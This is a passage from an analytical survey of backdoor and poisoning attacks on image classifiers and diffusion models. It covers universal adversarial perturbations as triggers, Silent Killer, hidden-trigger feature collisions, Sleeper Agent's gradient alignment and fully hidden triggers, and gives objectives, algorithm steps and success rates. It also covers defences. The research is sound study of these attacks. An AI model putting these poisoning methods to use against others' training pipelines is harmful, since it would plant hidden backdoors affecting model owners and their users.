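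The tenfold gap suggests that the boundaries near different images face in related directions. If the directions were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as a random one. To check, the researchers computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Each perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. They scaled the perturbations to length one, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

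The singular values fell slowly for random directions, as expected, but quickly for the real perturbations, which means that a few directions account for most of the collection. The researchers kept only the top 100 directions in a space of more than 150,000 pixel values and drew a random perturbation of norm 2,000 from their combinations. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images not used in the calculation, almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random perturbation.

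This is good evidence that the boundaries share directions, but the shared directions are only part of the reason for the UAP's 85%, as the researchers acknowledge. The algorithm searches for a combination of them that works on as many images as possible, rather than picking one at random.

Another explanation is that the UAP, though faint, contains features that affect the network more strongly than those of the image. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who compared a network's class scores for the clean image, the UAP alone and the two added together. The scores for the sum resembled those for the UAP much more than those for the image. A trigger must also outweigh everything else in the picture.

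### A faster method, from a paper on defence

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to train a network to resist UAPs. They computed ten UAPs for VGG-F, added them to about half of the training images, kept the correct labels and trained for five more epochs. The network learned to resist those ten, but a new UAP computed for it still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

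The obvious remedy is to compute new UAPs throughout training, but one method that did this took 20 times the computation of ordinary training, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021). Shafahi and colleagues needed a faster way to compute UAPs to make the defence practical. Their paper is therefore mainly about protecting models, and the attack is one step in the defence.

They dropped DeepFool and treated the UAP as one set of numbers to optimise over the whole sample:

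maximise (1/N) Σ min( L(f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ), β ), with no pixel of v larger than ε

The attacker looks for a v that maximizes the average loss for the correct labels. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the average. The cap β, which Shafahi and colleagues call clipping, prevents this.

Suppose one candidate for v raises the loss of one image to 100 and leaves nine others at 0.1, for an average of 10.09. Another raises the loss of all ten images to 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the correct label. It probably fools the model on all ten, but its average is only 3. Capping each image's loss at 9 lowers the first average to 0.99 and leaves the second at 3, so the more useful candidate now has the higher average. Shafahi and colleagues found that a cap of 9 gave a stronger attack on Inception-v3 than no cap.

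The update resembles PGD, except that a whole batch of images shares one perturbation:

new v = Π( v + α · sign(average ∇L over the batch) )

Normalising the gradient, for example by taking its sign, makes the perturbation much more effective. With a budget of 8 levels, plain gradient steps lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 42.6%, while signed steps lowered it to 13.8%.

| | Original algorithm | Stochastic-gradient version |
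|---|---|---|
| Images used for one update of v | One | A batch, for example 128 |
| Backward passes for each image | One per class considered, at every DeepFool step | One |
| Images that need a backward pass | Those the current v does not yet fool | All |
| Parallel computation | Each image must wait for the update before it | All images in a batch run together |

Which method takes less computation depends on whether one compares single updates or full passes through the sample. Suppose DeepFool takes two steps and considers ten classes. One update of the original algorithm then takes 20 backward passes, compared with 128 for a batch in the newer method. But the original algorithm makes an update for every image that still has its old label. If half of 5,000 images do, one pass through the sample takes 2,500 × 20 = 50,000 backward passes, compared with 5,000 for the newer method. With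 all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the original algorithm would need five million.

Shafahi and colleagues compared their method with the original algorithm, giving each the same 5,000 ImageNet images, ten passes and a limit of 10 levels of change per pixel. Their UAP lowered Inception-V1's accuracy on unseen images from 69.7% to 19.8%, while the original algorithm's UAP lowered it to 40.7%. On VGG-16, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 22.5% with their UAP and to 36.0% with the original algorithm's. Their method was also about 20 times as fast on Inception-V1 and about 6 times as fast on VGG-16. Ten passes may have been too few for the original algorithm, which normally runs until it reaches a chosen fooling rate, so the results compare the strength of the UAPs each method produces with limited computation.

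In the defence, called universal adversarial training, the trainer alternates between two updates for each batch, one to the weights to lower the loss on x + v with the correct labels, and one to the perturbation v to raise it. The trainer never resets v to zero, so v keeps adapting as the network changes. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. A more efficient version computes both gradients in the same backward pass and adds almost no computation.

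On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a universal attack rose from 9.2% for an ordinary network to 91.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.5%. The version that needs less compute reached 86.1% under attack. Results were weaker on ImageNet, where an AlexNet's accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0% and its clean accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points.

### From perturbation to trigger

To turn a UAP v into a trigger, an attacker computes it on a surrogate model, adds it to some training images and lets the victim train on them. The attacker usually gives these poisoned images the target label, so the network learns to rely on v. Universal adversarial training, a defence, uses much the same kind of image, x + v, but keeps the correct label for x so that the network learns to disregard v.

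An arbitrary trigger, such as a yellow square, means nothing in particular to a clean network, and training has to create the response. A UAP aimed at the target class already moves a clean network some way towards that class. Training can strengthen this existing weakness, and so a perturbation too faint to mislead a clean model might still work as a trigger. (Defenders have also put this link between UAPs and backdoors to use, searching for UAPs in order to find backdoors.)

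Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built a trigger on this principle in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*. They changed the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in two ways. The loop runs only over images of one source class, and DeepFool pushes each image towards the boundary with one target class instead of the nearest boundary. The second change saves computation because each step needs the gradients of only two class scores, however many classes there are.

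The resulting mask only has to bring images closer to the target class, not mislead the surrogate, because training on the poisoned images then teaches the victim model to associate the mask with that class. Liao and colleagues gave the poisoned images the target label, so this is not a clean-label attack.

They tested the mask on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with a budget of 10 levels and a surrogate whose architecture differed from the victim's. The table gives average success over five pairs of classes. For one pair, the attack aims to make the victim classify "no entry" signs as "ahead only". The poisoned images made up between 1.7% and 4.7% of the training data.

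| Poisoned images | Success when the attacker had the training data | Success when the attacker had only separate images |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.8% | 88.1% |
| 6,000 | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| 8,000 | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | 91.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in all eight cases. The attack also worked on an already trained model that was receiving updates. With 4 to 10 poisoned images in every batch of 128, the success rate ranged from 85% to 93% for an attacker who knew neither the model nor its training data, and from 94% to 96% for one who knew both.

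Stopping backdoor training too early can leave an attacker with a weak backdoor or a noticeably less accurate model, as a CIFAR-10 experiment showed. Liao and colleagues updated a trained VGG-16 to label airplanes with the mask as birds. The network soon learned the backdoor, but then its clean accuracy dropped by about 8 percentage points. As accuracy recovered, attack success fell to 10%. After roughly 500 batches, attack success had passed 98% and clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of its original level.

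Liao and colleagues note that their mask can redirect an unpoisoned model if its budget is very large, but the mask is then no longer hidden. This suggests that at 10 levels the attack depended heavily on poisoning, and not just on the model's existing weakness. The mask also did better than a fixed grid of brightened pixels made without using a model. They take this as a sign that networks learn a perturbation more easily if they already respond to it. However, the grid changed only a quarter of the pixels, so the mask may have done better simply because it changed more of the image.

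AdvDoor, an attack from 2021, uses the same kind of trigger, called a "targeted universal adversarial perturbation" (TUAP). As Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023) describe it in *Silent Killer*, the attacker computes a perturbation that moves a surrogate model's predictions from the source class to the target class, adds it to source-class images and changes their labels. They give AdvDoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 as 96% to 100%.

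### Keeping the labels correct

Lederer and colleagues asked whether a TUAP would still work if every poisoned image kept its correct label, which means the attacker can add the trigger only to images from the target class. They poisoned 1% of each training set, using 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 16 levels and 600 MNIST digits with a budget of 64.

The average success rate on CIFAR-10 was between 82% and 96%, depending on the network. On MNIST it was 78.7%, but of the 90 pairs of source and target digits, one had a success rate of only 24.7% and another 26.5%.

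Their explanation is that when a picture of a car is labelled "horse", the trigger is the only feature that predicts the label. If the picture does show a horse, a network that recognises horses easily can predict the label from the horse itself, so training does little to make it learn the trigger.

Silent Killer, their own attack, keeps the TUAP as the trigger at test time but adjusts the poisoned images further. It uses two losses. The victim's loss, L_v, is the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels, which the victim will minimise in training. The attacker's loss, L_a, is the loss on triggered source-class images with the target label, which the attacker wants to be small but cannot train on directly. The attacker alters the poisoned images to minimise

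A = 1 − cos( ∇L_v, ∇L_a )

Both gradients are taken with respect to the surrogate's weights, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. A is 0 if the gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. When A is small, a training step that lowers the victim's loss should also lower the attacker's. This method, gradient alignment, comes from Sleeper Agent, an earlier attack that used a visible patch.

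The attacker adds the trigger to each poisoned image, then makes further changes specific to that image, within the same budget. These changes take more computation than an ordinary adversarial perturbation because A already contains gradients, and the attacker has to differentiate it again with respect to the pixels.

| Dataset and network | Trigger added to target-class images | With gradient alignment |
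|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 78.7% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 98.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the simpler attack's. In the CIFAR-10 rows, however, the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. With different architectures, success ranged from 32.4% (MobileNetV2 surrogate, ResNet-18 victim) to 95.6% (VGG11 surrogate, MobileNetV2 victim). The choice of surrogate can therefore matter more than gradient alignment. On larger images, the attack has been tested only on one pair of classes from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where 185 poisoned images gave 76% success.

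Lederer and colleagues also measured what a UAP contributes as a trigger. They poisoned the training images by gradient alignment, using a colourful patch of 8 by 8 pixels as the trigger, then repeated the attack after optimising the patch's colours as a UAP. The success rate rose from 57.4% to 95.9% on ResNet-18, from 25.3% to 97.4% on VGG11 and from 15.0% to 41.7% on MobileNetV2. They also observed that gradient alignment worked best where the UAP was strongest to begin with.

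Both findings fit the idea that the poisoning builds on an existing weakness. That weakness may explain much of the result when few images are poisoned. Silent Killer reportedly works with as few as 50 poisoned images, 0.1% of the training set.

Another clean-label attack, Narcissus, needs no images of the source class to make its trigger. The attacker optimises one perturbation on target-class images so that a surrogate model assigns their correct label even higher confidence. As Lederer and colleagues describe it, the perturbation stays within 16 levels in the poisoned images, but the attacker has to strengthen it to 48 levels at test time, which makes it fairly visible. When they held it to 16 levels throughout, the success rate on the three CIFAR-10 networks was between 59% and 85%.

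### When the attacker lacks a good surrogate

All these attacks depend on a surrogate that resembles the victim, and Lederer and colleagues trained theirs on the victim's own training set. An attacker who adds images to one of several public sources would not have that data. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who have only a few of the victim's images, only some of the classes, or images of a different kind.

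Li and colleagues found that backdoor attacks became much weaker under such limits. UAP triggers held up relatively well, but the researchers attributed this to a surrogate trained on the complete training set, which their attacker could not have.

CLIP-UAP instead uses CLIP, a public network trained on images paired with captions, as the surrogate for computing a universal perturbation. CLIP maps pictures and sentences to vectors in the same feature space, so the attacker can use it as a classifier without training it. For each class, the attacker writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and measures how closely its vector matches the picture's. Dividing each match by the sum of all the matches gives a score for each class. The attacker can compute gradients of these scores with respect to the pixels, as with any other surrogate.

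A companion technique weakens the ordinary content of the poisoned images, which Li and colleagues, like Lederer and colleagues, regard as competition for the trigger. For each image x, the attacker looks for a change d, within a budget of 8 levels, that minimises

‖ CLIP scores of (x + d) − (1/C, …, 1/C) ‖²

C is the number of classes, so the ideal result is an image to which CLIP assigns equal probability for every class. A network trained on this image then has to rely more on the trigger. The attacker runs 50 steps of PGD per image, or 25,000 pairs of forward and backward passes for 500 images. Training a CIFAR-10 surrogate would take far more passes, although each pass through CLIP probably requires far more computation than one through a small CIFAR-10 network.

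Li and colleagues tested their techniques on three datasets and three victim models. They report that CLIP-UAP outperformed existing triggers when the attacker had limited data, and that in some settings their techniques were more than twice as successful as earlier attacks. These results largely answer the objection about surrogates, at least for everyday objects. CLIP will probably be less useful where it can't tell the classes apart, as might happen with specialised medical or industrial images.

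### Triggers for image generators

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) as a trigger for diffusion models, which generate images rather than classify them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually over many steps until an image appears. A backdoored model works normally unless the noise contains the trigger, in which case it produces one particular image the attacker chose. In this scenario, the attacker trains the model and publishes it for others to download.

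Han and colleagues first tried the original UAP algorithm and found that it gave relatively weak triggers. They replaced it with a generator that takes random numbers and outputs two things: a perturbation τ and a slight spatial distortion of the image. The generator trains against an ordinary image classifier, such as a VGG or a ResNet, and learns to make the classifier change its answer. The attacker then discards the distortion and keeps τ as the trigger. While the diffusion model trains, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a backdoor loss:

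η_c L_clean + η_p L_backdoor

The backdoor loss trains the model to produce the chosen picture when the input contains the trigger. Han and colleagues report higher attack success at low poisoning rates than earlier attacks achieved with visible triggers, such as a grey box or a pair of glasses. They tested three kinds of diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits.

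A UAP misleads a classifier by pushing images across the boundaries between classes. A diffusion model has no such boundaries, so the trigger probably works for a different reason here. According to Han and colleagues, the trigger slightly shifts the average of the starting noise, and the model learns to treat the shifted noise as a separate starting point that leads to the attacker's picture. On this account, the model learns the whole response during the poisoned training. The UAP would serve mainly as a faint pattern with no recognisable shape, and its power to mislead classifiers might matter little.

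### Two meanings of "universal"

Papers about hidden triggers use "universal" in different senses. A universal perturbation works on most images, while a universal backdoor, such as IU by Lin and colleagues, gives the attacker control over every class. UIBDiffusion describes its backdoor attack as "universal" in a third sense.

| Term | What "universal" refers to | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
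| Universal adversarial perturbation | Most images | One |
| Universal backdoor, as in IU | All target classes | One per class, so 1,000 for ImageNet |
| "Universal" in UIBDiffusion | All images and many diffusion models | One |

Universal perturbations and universal backdoors do not imply each other. The original UAPs send most images to a few dominant labels, and the mask of Liao and colleagues connects one source class with one target class. Conversely, an attacker could build a universal backdoor from 1,000 visible patches. Univ, the attack that IU extends, uses noticeable triggers derived from the class codes by a fixed rule.

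IU combines the two ideas. Each of its 1,000 patterns is a targeted universal perturbation, and together they make up the universal backdoor.

Lin and colleagues also offer a simple account of how such a pattern acts on a network. Let φ(x) be the activations just before the last layer, and let w_k be the weights that turn them into the score for class k. Adding the trigger T moves the activations by an average of

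s = E[ φ(x + T) − φ(x) ]

The target class t then gains (w_t − w_k)·s on class k. To move an image into the target class, this gain must exceed the lead that the original class had. Lin and colleagues say that the gain only needs to be positive for most other classes, which is not sufficient. If "dog" leads "ship" by 6 and the trigger gives "ship" a gain of 4, the network still classifies the image as "dog".

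The formula helps explain how poisoning can strengthen an existing weakness. A UAP gives the target class some gain in a clean network. Training on poisoned images can increase that gain by making the earlier layers respond more strongly to the trigger, which lengthens s, or by turning the target's weights w_t towards s. In the example, poisoning would have to raise the gain for "ship" from 4 to just over 6, rather than from 0 as it would with a trigger that had no effect on the clean network.

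## Hidden-trigger optimisation

Silent Killer and the other attacks based on universal perturbations hide the trigger by making it faint. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) instead keep the trigger out of the training data. Their trigger is a small colourful patch that is plainly visible at test time. The poisoned images look like ordinary pictures of the target class and have correct labels, yet a model trained on them tends to give the target label to source-class images with the patch.

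The method therefore does not help an attacker who needs an invisible trigger at test time. Saha and colleagues argue that ease of use matters more at that stage. Putting a patch on a picture is simpler than applying the faint mask of Liao and colleagues, which changes many pixels.

### Feature collision

The method adapts the feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, devised to make a model misclassify one particular test image t. (Shafahi also led the work on universal adversarial training.) The attacker starts from an image b of another class and turns it into the poisoned image x by repeating two steps, a gradient step and an averaging step:

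x̂ = x − λ · ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

new x = (x̂ + λβ · b) / (1 + λβ)

The gradient step, of size λ, brings the features of x closer to those of t. The averaging step pulls every pixel part of the way back to its value in b. If a pixel is 120 in b, the gradient step has taken it to 130, and λβ is 0.25, the averaging step gives (130 + 0.25 × 120) / 1.25 = 128.

Shafahi and colleagues first tried the attack on transfer learning, in which the victim downloads a trained network, trains only its last layer for a new task, and uses the other layers as a fixed feature extractor. They trained the last layer of Inception-v3 to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs and one poisoned image. They did this 1,099 times, each with a different test image as t, and the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

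The last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in feature space. The poisoned image lies next to t but has b's label, so the boundary has to turn until the poisoned image is on b's side, and t usually ends up there too. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average in these experiments. The perfect score is partly due to the small dataset. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it was certain to fit the poisoned image.

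The attack failed when the researchers trained every layer. They tested it on a small version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, using CIFAR-10 and one poisoned frog image meant to make the network misclassify one airplane. This time, training changed the early layers and hardly moved the boundary. The poisoned frog's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of the other airplanes.

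A feature collision exploits imperfections in the early layers, and training on the poisoned image with its correct label repairs them. Shafahi and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, which also uses perturbed images with correct labels. To keep the poisoned images close to the target image t in feature space, they needed about 50 poisoned images, each overlaid with t at 30% opacity. Even then, the attack made the network label a chosen bird as a dog only about 60% of the time.

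### From one test image to a trigger

Saha and colleagues replaced the single test image t with source-class images that carry the patch. To paste a patch p on a source image s, they compute

s̃ = s · (1 − m) + p · m

where the mask m is 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere. The attacker then takes an image b from the target class and looks for the poisoned image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel of x more than ε from b

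A hard budget replaces the penalty β. In most experiments, f gives the activations of AlexNet's second-to-last layer.

In one experiment, the source class was "unicycle" and the target class was "partridge". A poisoned image looks like a partridge and is labelled "partridge", but the features AlexNet extracts from it resemble those of a unicycle with a patch. The training set also contains plain unicycles with the correct label. To fit both kinds of image, the last layer has to separate the features of patched unicycles from those of plain ones, so it learns to respond to the patch.

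A poisoned image made from one patched picture might work only for that picture, with the patch in that position. The attacker wants a backdoor that works on new pictures and with the patch anywhere, so the algorithm optimises K poisoned images together:

1. Start with K images from the target class.
2. Draw K random source images and paste the patch on each at a random position.
3. Pair each poisoned image with a different patched image that is close to it in feature space.
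4. Take one gradient step that moves the features of each poisoned image towards those of its partner.
5. Move any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value, and go back to step 2.

The patched images change at every iteration, so the poisoned images move towards the region of feature space where patched source images generally lie, not towards any single patched image. Saha and colleagues took this idea from universal perturbations, which also have to work across many images.

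The one-to-one pairing spreads the poisoned images over that region. If each moved towards its nearest patched image, many might end up near the same few. An exact method for finding the best set of pairs exists, but Saha and colleagues use a faster, greedy one that goes through the poisoned images in order and pairs each with the nearest patched image still available.

Greedy pairing does not always find the smallest total distance. Suppose poisoned image A is at distance 3 from patched image 1 and 4 from patched image 2, while poisoned image B is at distances 3.5 and 9. Greedy pairing matches A with image 1, which leaves image 2 for B, for a total of 12. Matching A with image 2 and B with image 1 gives a total of 7.5. Since the algorithm draws new patched images and makes new pairs thousands of times, one bad pairing probably does little harm.

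Step 5 uses the projection from PGD. Unlike the averaging step in a feature collision, this projection changes only pixels that exceed the budget.

### Results with a frozen feature extractor

Saha and colleagues chose ten random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, the victim took a trained AlexNet, froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer from scratch to tell the two classes apart. The attacker used 200 images per class to make the poison, the victim trained on 800 others per class, and the researchers tested the resulting classifier on another 100.

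The patch was a random 4 by 4 grid of colours, enlarged to 30 by 30 pixels, or 1.8% of the image. With ε set to 16 levels, the researchers ran 5,000 iterations in batches of 100, which took about five minutes per batch on one graphics card. They made 400 poisoned images and added the 100 with the lowest loss to the 800 ordinary target-class images. At test time, they pasted the patch on each source image at ten random positions.

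A clean model classified 98.7% of patched source images correctly, while a poisoned model classified 43.7% correctly. Accuracy on images without the patch fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%. Because there are only two classes, the attack success rate was 56.3%, which makes the backdoor far less reliable than LIRA's. The clean model's accuracy shows that the patch has almost no effect by itself, so the drop to 43.7% is due to the poisoning. This is harder to establish for triggers that start out as universal perturbations.

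The attack worked about as well on other ImageNet pairs, including pairs of dog breeds.

| Class pairs | Accuracy on patched source images, clean model | Same, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet, chosen by hand | 99.7% | 42.8% |
| ImageNet, two dog breeds | 94.7% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 99.3% | 18.2% |

The attack had easier conditions on CIFAR-10. The attacker made 800 poisoned images for a class with 1,500 training images. The patch covered 6.25% of the image and was always in the same corner.

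Accuracy on patched source images fell from 63.0% with a patch of 15 by 15 pixels to 11.8% with one of 60 by 60. Saha and colleagues point out that a large patch can also cover the main object, so part of that drop may not be due to the backdoor. The budget ε had little effect, with accuracies of 46.0%, 43.7% and 42.2% for values of 8, 16 and 32.

They also varied the number of poisoned images and compared the attack with BadNets, whose poisoned images show the patch and have the wrong label. Lower accuracy again means a stronger attack.

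| Poisoned images added | Accuracy on patched source images, hidden trigger | Same, BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 21.4% | 22.3% |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between class pairs, which is about 15 percentage points, so hiding the trigger weakened the attack very little here. The frozen layers help explain why, because only the last layer is trained, and it receives features rather than pixels. A BadNets image gives it the features of a patched unicycle with the label "partridge", and a hidden-trigger image gives it nearly the same features with the same label. If the earlier layers were also trained, the two kinds of image would no longer be almost equivalent.

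More classes make the attack harder. With a 20-class model and 400 poisoned images, 69.3% of patched images from one chosen source class got the target label. When the attacker tried to redirect images from every other class, the success rate was 30.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing. With a model covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes and one source class, the success rate was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63.4% with 1,000. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training photographs, so 1,000 poisoned images would make up a large part of the class.

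### What happens when the features change

The poisoned images resemble patched source images only in the feature space for which the attacker made them. Saha and colleagues therefore expected the attack to weaken if the victim retrained more layers. To test this, they made the poison using features from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the final layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained all three layers after the convolutional ones, so attack success fell from 49.6% to 35.4%.

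They call this "reasonably successful", but the convolutional layers stayed frozen, which makes the test milder than it may seem. Retraining changed only the layers that use the features the attacker had matched, and left the features themselves unchanged. The experiment does not cover a victim who retrains the whole network, the case in which the single poisoned frog image had failed.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the attack independently. They began with conditions similar to the original CIFAR-10 experiment: 800 poisoned images, a modified AlexNet and an 8-by-8-pixel patch. They then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials for each.

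| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 69% |
| Patch of 5 by 5 pixels | 33% |
| Feature extractor trained on another dataset, CIFAR-100 | 25% |
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 20% |
| ResNet-18 in place of AlexNet | 18% |
| Feature extractor trained with random crops and flips | 11% |
| Poison made on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

Data augmentation, the standard practice of training on random crops and flips, made the attack much less effective, even though the feature extractor was still frozen and known to the attacker. Augmentation also raised this AlexNet's accuracy on ordinary test images from 77% to 84%, so perhaps the better-trained network had fewer of the imperfections that a feature collision exploits.

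The CIFAR-100 row reports a test that corrects a flaw in the original experiments, which trained and adapted the network on the same dataset. In transfer learning, the victim normally takes a network trained on one dataset and adapts it to another.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also designed a common benchmark for poisoning attacks, which limits the change to any pixel value to 8 levels and uses a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. In the transfer-learning part, the victim adapts a frozen CIFAR-100 network to 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other part, the victim trains a network from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 500 of them poisoned.

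| Victim | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen extractor that the attacker knows | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Frozen extractor that the attacker does not know | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Network trained from scratch | 2.67% | 0.0% |

These conditions are not obviously harsher than those Saha and colleagues used. The 25 poisoned images are a tenth of the target class, compared with a ninth in the main ImageNet experiment, and the patch covers slightly more of the picture, but the victim has to choose among ten classes instead of two. The attack fails against networks trained from scratch because it depends on a fixed feature extractor, but this does not explain why it succeeds only 10% of the time against a frozen extractor that the attacker knows. The original results seem to depend on several favourable conditions at once.

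Even a tenth of a class may be more than an attacker can supply. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and checked where the first 100 results came from. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 of them, depending on the class.

They also warn against comparing attacks by the percentage of poisoned data alone. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the hidden-trigger attack had a success rate of 26% when the set contained 500 images and 62% when it contained 40,000.

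### Matching gradients instead of features

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, set out to plant a hidden-trigger backdoor in a network that the victim trains from scratch. As in the original attack, the trigger is a visible patch that appears only at test time. The attacker's problem is again one minimisation nested inside another:

minimise L( f_θ(s̃), target class ), where θ are the weights that the victim gets by training on the poisoned data

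Solving this exactly would require differentiating through the victim's whole training run, which is impractical for a deep network. The attacker therefore uses gradient alignment, which Silent Killer later adopted, so that a training step on the correctly labelled poisoned images also trains the model to respond to the patch.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) had used the same idea to make a network misclassify a single unaltered test image. A backdoor is harder to achieve because it has to work on patched images the attacker has never seen.

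A feature collision places the poisoned images at a chosen point in feature space, and the victim's training then changes that space. Gradient alignment works with the direction in which training moves the weights, in every layer. It has a similar weakness, however, because the attacker has to compute the gradients at some particular set of weights, and the victim's weights keep changing. Two additions make the alignment last longer:

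- The attacker poisons the target-class images with the largest gradients, since these have the most influence on training.
- The attacker stops several times during the optimisation, retrains the surrogate on the current poisoned data and continues with the new weights.

Souri and colleagues measured what each part contributes. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, with a budget of 16 levels, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

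| Version of the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gradient alignment, patch always in one corner | 19.3% |
| Gradient alignment, patch at random positions | 34.0% |
| The same, with retraining | 59.4% |
| The same, with selected images but no retraining | 63.5% |
| The same, with both | 85.3% |

Gradient alignment alone was therefore not enough. With both additions, the attack also succeeded 72.9% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 75.2% on VGG11, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points on any of the three networks. In a direct comparison on the same class pairs, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.5% of the time on average, compared with 4.1% for the attack of Saha and colleagues. The 4.1% figure agrees with the 2.67% in the benchmark, but the two results are not fully independent because Goldblum and Goldstein worked on both papers.

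The attack needs a larger budget than the frozen-extractor results might suggest. Reducing the budget from 16 levels to 8 lowered success on ResNet-18 from 85.3% to 37.3%, whereas the same change lowered the success of Saha and colleagues' attack by only 2.3 percentage points. Success also fell from 72.5% with 250 poisoned images to 24.7% with 50.

The attack is still harder when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. Poison made on a single ResNet-18 worked about 30% of the time on other architectures. When the attacker used two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 networks together as surrogates, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time on ResNet-18 and 46.5% on VGG11.

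Poisoning about 500 ImageNet images, or 0.05% of the training set, gave the attack a 44% success rate on ResNet-18. Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points, more than on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeds far more often than the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, but it still fails on most patched images.

These gains require much more gradient computation. In the original attack, each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass per poisoned image, plus a forward pass for its patched partner. Making 100 poisoned images takes 500,000 forward-backward pairs. The attacker can use a public network without training anything.

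Sleeper Agent optimises the poison for 250 steps, or 125,000 image updates for 500 images. As in Silent Killer, each update takes more computation than an ordinary pair of passes. Training the surrogate takes most of the computation. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker trained it once and retrained it four times, for 40 epochs each time, which took ten million pairs of passes. Retraining eight times instead of four raised success by only 1.2 percentage points, so Souri and colleagues settled on four.

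The ImageNet experiment started from a public network and retrained it twice, for 80 epochs each time. At about 1.3 million images per epoch, this took roughly 200 million pairs of forward and backward passes, on much larger pictures, to make about 500 poisoned images. The retraining doubled the attack's success rate from 22% to 44%.

Some later attacks need more computation and others need less. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) adds a stage before the optimisation. The attacker generates suitable images with a diffusion model instead of selecting them from an existing dataset, and the gradient-alignment objective weakly steers the model towards images that will make strong poison. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that computes its trigger from a formula, without a surrogate or optimisation. It reportedly outperforms earlier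 clean-label attacks that keep their changes within a set limit.

### Hiding the trigger at test time as well

Narisada, Hidano and Fukushima (2023), in *Fully Hidden Dynamic Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the visible patch with a faint change that the attacker computes for each image. Their attack runs the algorithm of Saha and colleagues twice. The first run makes the triggered source images, and the second makes the poison:

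1. Find the image s̃ that minimises ‖f(s̃) − f(b)‖, with no pixel more than ε from the source image s.
2. Find the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(s̃)‖, with no pixel more than ε from the target-class image b.

A triggered unicycle therefore still looks like a unicycle but has features close to those of a partridge. The attack then moves the poisoned partridge towards the triggered unicycle in feature space. The order matters because the poison has to match the images that the attacker will use at test time. Only the poisoned target-class images go into the training set, because adding the triggered unicycles with their correct label would train the model to resist the attack.

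Narisada and colleagues used AlexNet and the same ten ImageNet pairs as Saha and colleagues. With a budget of 16 levels and 100 poisoned images, they report an attack success rate of 100%, compared with 55.1% when they reran the patch attack. They also tested the triggered images on unpoisoned models, and those results affect how the 100% should be interpreted.

| Budget ε | Success on a clean model | Success after adding 100 poisoned images |
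|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 100% |

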